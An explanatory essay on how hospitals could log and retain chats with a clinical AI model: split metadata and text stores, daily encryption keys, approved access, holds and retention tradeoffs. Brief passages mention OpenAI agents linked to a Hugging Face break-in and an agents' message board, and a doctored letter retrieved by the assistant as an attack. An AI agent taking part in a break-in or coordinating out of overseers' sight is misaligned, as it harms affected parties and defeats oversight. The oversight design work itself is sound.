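
### Two stores with different periods

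The hospital can keep events and text for different periods by storing them separately. When a nurse sends a question, software creates a random identifier for the chat. It writes the time, account, model version, tool calls and hashes of retrieved documents to the event store, and the prompt, documents and reply to the text store. Both records contain the identifier, so an investigator with access to both stores can match them. Engineers normally see only the event store, which remains complete after the hospital deletes the text.

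The hospital should limit the metadata store to fixed codes and numbers where it can, so that prompts don't end up there in error messages. The metadata still needs protection, because the accounts identify nurses and the drug codes may reveal a patient's illness.

### Encryption and deletion

Encrypting the text protects it from a thief only if the thief can't also reach the keys. The hospital could have its privacy team run a separate key service, which creates a pair of keys each day. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but only the private key can decrypt it. The process has three steps:

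1. The logging software creates a new key for each chat and encrypts the text with it.
2. It encrypts that chat key with the day's public key, stores it beside the text and erases the unencrypted copy.
3. To open a chat later, an authorised person asks the key service to decrypt that one chat key.

If the logging software encrypts chats with public keys and only the privacy team holds the private keys, the software can add chats to the store but can't read old ones. The storage administrators can't read them either, and the privacy team has no access to the encrypted text. A thief has to break into both the store and the system that holds the private keys, or copy chats while the assistant is processing them, when encryption at rest doesn't protect them.

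This design also makes deletion easier. Ordinary deletion may miss copies in backups, which an administrator can't always edit. If the key service destroys each day's private key after seven days, every stored copy of that day's text becomes unreadable. An intruder who copied the encrypted store for months and then broke into the key service could read only the last seven days.

AESIA defines destruction as deletion "beyond any possible reconstruction". The hospital meets that standard only if it destroys every copy of the private key, including backups. It must also find and delete any decrypted chats that someone has exported to a spreadsheet or an email.

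Deleting a daily key makes every patient's chat from that day unreadable, so the hospital can't use it to erase only one. If Mrs Lind asked for erasure on the second day, the hospital would delete her chat and its encrypted key from the live store, and any backup would become unreadable within the week. The hospital would also have to check the metadata for information about her.

### Approved and logged access

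Two people should have to agree before anyone opens a chat. An investigator names the incident, lists the chats and gives a reason. Someone from another team approves or rejects the request, and the key service decrypts only the approved chats. If each approval covers at most 50 chats, an investigator who deceives the approver once can read no more than 50, not the whole store.

The key service should also keep an access log. AESIA recommends recording who opened a record, their level of permission, where they were, and the date and time. EU law requires more of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, whose access logs must make it possible to establish the reason for each consultation and, as far as possible, who received the data (*Chapter VIII Data Protection*). The office may use these logs only for limited purposes, such as checking that the processing was lawful. A hospital should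 restrict its access log too, since the log shows which nurses and patients someone has investigated.

Users may not expect people to read their chats. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. The users allege that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The hospital should tell its nurses in advance who may open their chats and why.

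### Holds for a named incident

A *hold* suspends deletion of records needed for an investigation or lawsuit. It should specify the incident, the records, the person responsible and a review date. An instruction to "keep everything until further notice" specifies none of these, and staff can easily forget to lift it once the investigation ends.

With daily keys, the key service can hold records for an investigation by decrypting their chat keys and encrypting them again with a key for that incident. It then destroys the day's key as usual, so the other chats still expire on time. When the investigation ends, destroying the incident key deletes the held text.

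The Digital Omnibus ties deletion to purpose in a similar way. If a company uses sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to correct bias in an AI system, it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The hospital could apply the same rule to its holds, except where a court has ordered it to keep the data.

### A design for 100,000 requests a day

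Suppose 50 hospitals share one assistant and each sends it 2,000 requests a day. At one transcript per request, that makes 100,000 transcripts a day. If the hospitals keep every transcript for 180 days, a thief who copies the readable store once gets 18 million. If they keep text for seven days, the thief gets 700,000, along with any flagged or held chats. The table shows the seven-day design, assuming that software flags one chat in 1,000.

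| Record | Kept for | Number stored at once | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 7 days | 700,000 | Investigators, with approval |
| Metadata and safety events | 180 days | 18 million | Engineers and security staff |
| Flagged chats | Up to 180 days | Up to 18,000 | Reviewers, with approval |
| Chats on hold | Until the incident closes | Depends on the incident | Investigators of that incident |

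If the hospitals have to comply with the AI Act, 180 days is slightly too short. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the hospitals should keep the required events for at least 184 days.

The flagged chats can become the larger risk. If software flags 1% of requests, the hospitals store up to 180,000 flagged chats. At 5%, they store up to 900,000, more than the whole week's text. Reviewers therefore need a deadline for checking each flag, and should delete false alarms at once. One analyst might manage the 100 flags a day that come from flagging one request in 1,000, but flagging 5% produces 5,000 a day.

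A short retention period also gives little protection against a broad court order. If a court made the hospitals preserve all text for 136 days, as OpenAI had to, the store would grow from 700,000 transcripts to about 14.3 million. The hospitals could ask the court to limit the order to certain wards or dates, and use the metadata to help decide which ones to propose.

### What seven days would defeat

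The metadata would still show which accounts used the assistant, which model version answered, and whether an interaction check ran. If staff discovered a doctored letter in the third month, they could search for its hash and find every chat that had retrieved it. But they could not read what the assistant had told the nurses in those chats, or search old prompts for a kind of attack that nobody had known to flag.

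Seven days is also short compared with the time organisations take to discover incidents. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began, so a seven-day store would already have deleted the earliest records. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected records 16 days after discovering its own breach. If a supplier told the hospitals about a theft that late, the hospitals could no longer read the stolen chats to find out whom to warn.

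Complaints may take even longer. If Mrs Lind bled two weeks after the nurse's question and nobody had flagged the chat, the hospital would know that the assistant had checked ibuprofen against warfarin, but not how it had worded its advice. Copying the advice into her chart would solve part of this problem.

Even the hospitals' longer, 180-day limit for flagged chats would be too short in some cases. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account in June 2025 for violating its rules on violent content, more than seven months before the shooting. Under that limit, a flagged chat from the account would have expired before anyone sued.

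The hospitals could choose a period between seven and 180 days. Each extra day of text adds 100,000 transcripts, so keeping 30 days would expose 3 million. To decide whether that is worthwhile, they could measure how long it took in past incidents before someone first needed the text. If most requests came within three weeks, 21 days would be easier to defend than seven or 180.

### Objections from the three views

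People who want to record everything would object that the surviving evidence depends on what the flagging software catches. If it misses an attack, only metadata remains after a week. OpenAI's first search missed most of the transcripts that mentioned the agents' message board, and investigators could read them later only because OpenAI had kept them. These critics might accept the approvals and separate keys but insist on keeping the text for 180 days.

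Minimisers would object that 700,000 private conversations are still a large target, and that the 18 million metadata entries could show that a nurse had repeatedly asked about one patient or worked at unusual hours. They would rather store text only after an alarm and delete most account identifiers sooner.

People who want software to analyse records without anyone reading them would object to the human reviewers reading flagged text, especially since many flags turn out to be false. They would have the software process each day's text in a closed environment and release only totals, which the hospitals could keep instead of individual metadata. Deleting the text after a week would limit this method too, because the software could not answer questions that researchers first thought of in the second month.
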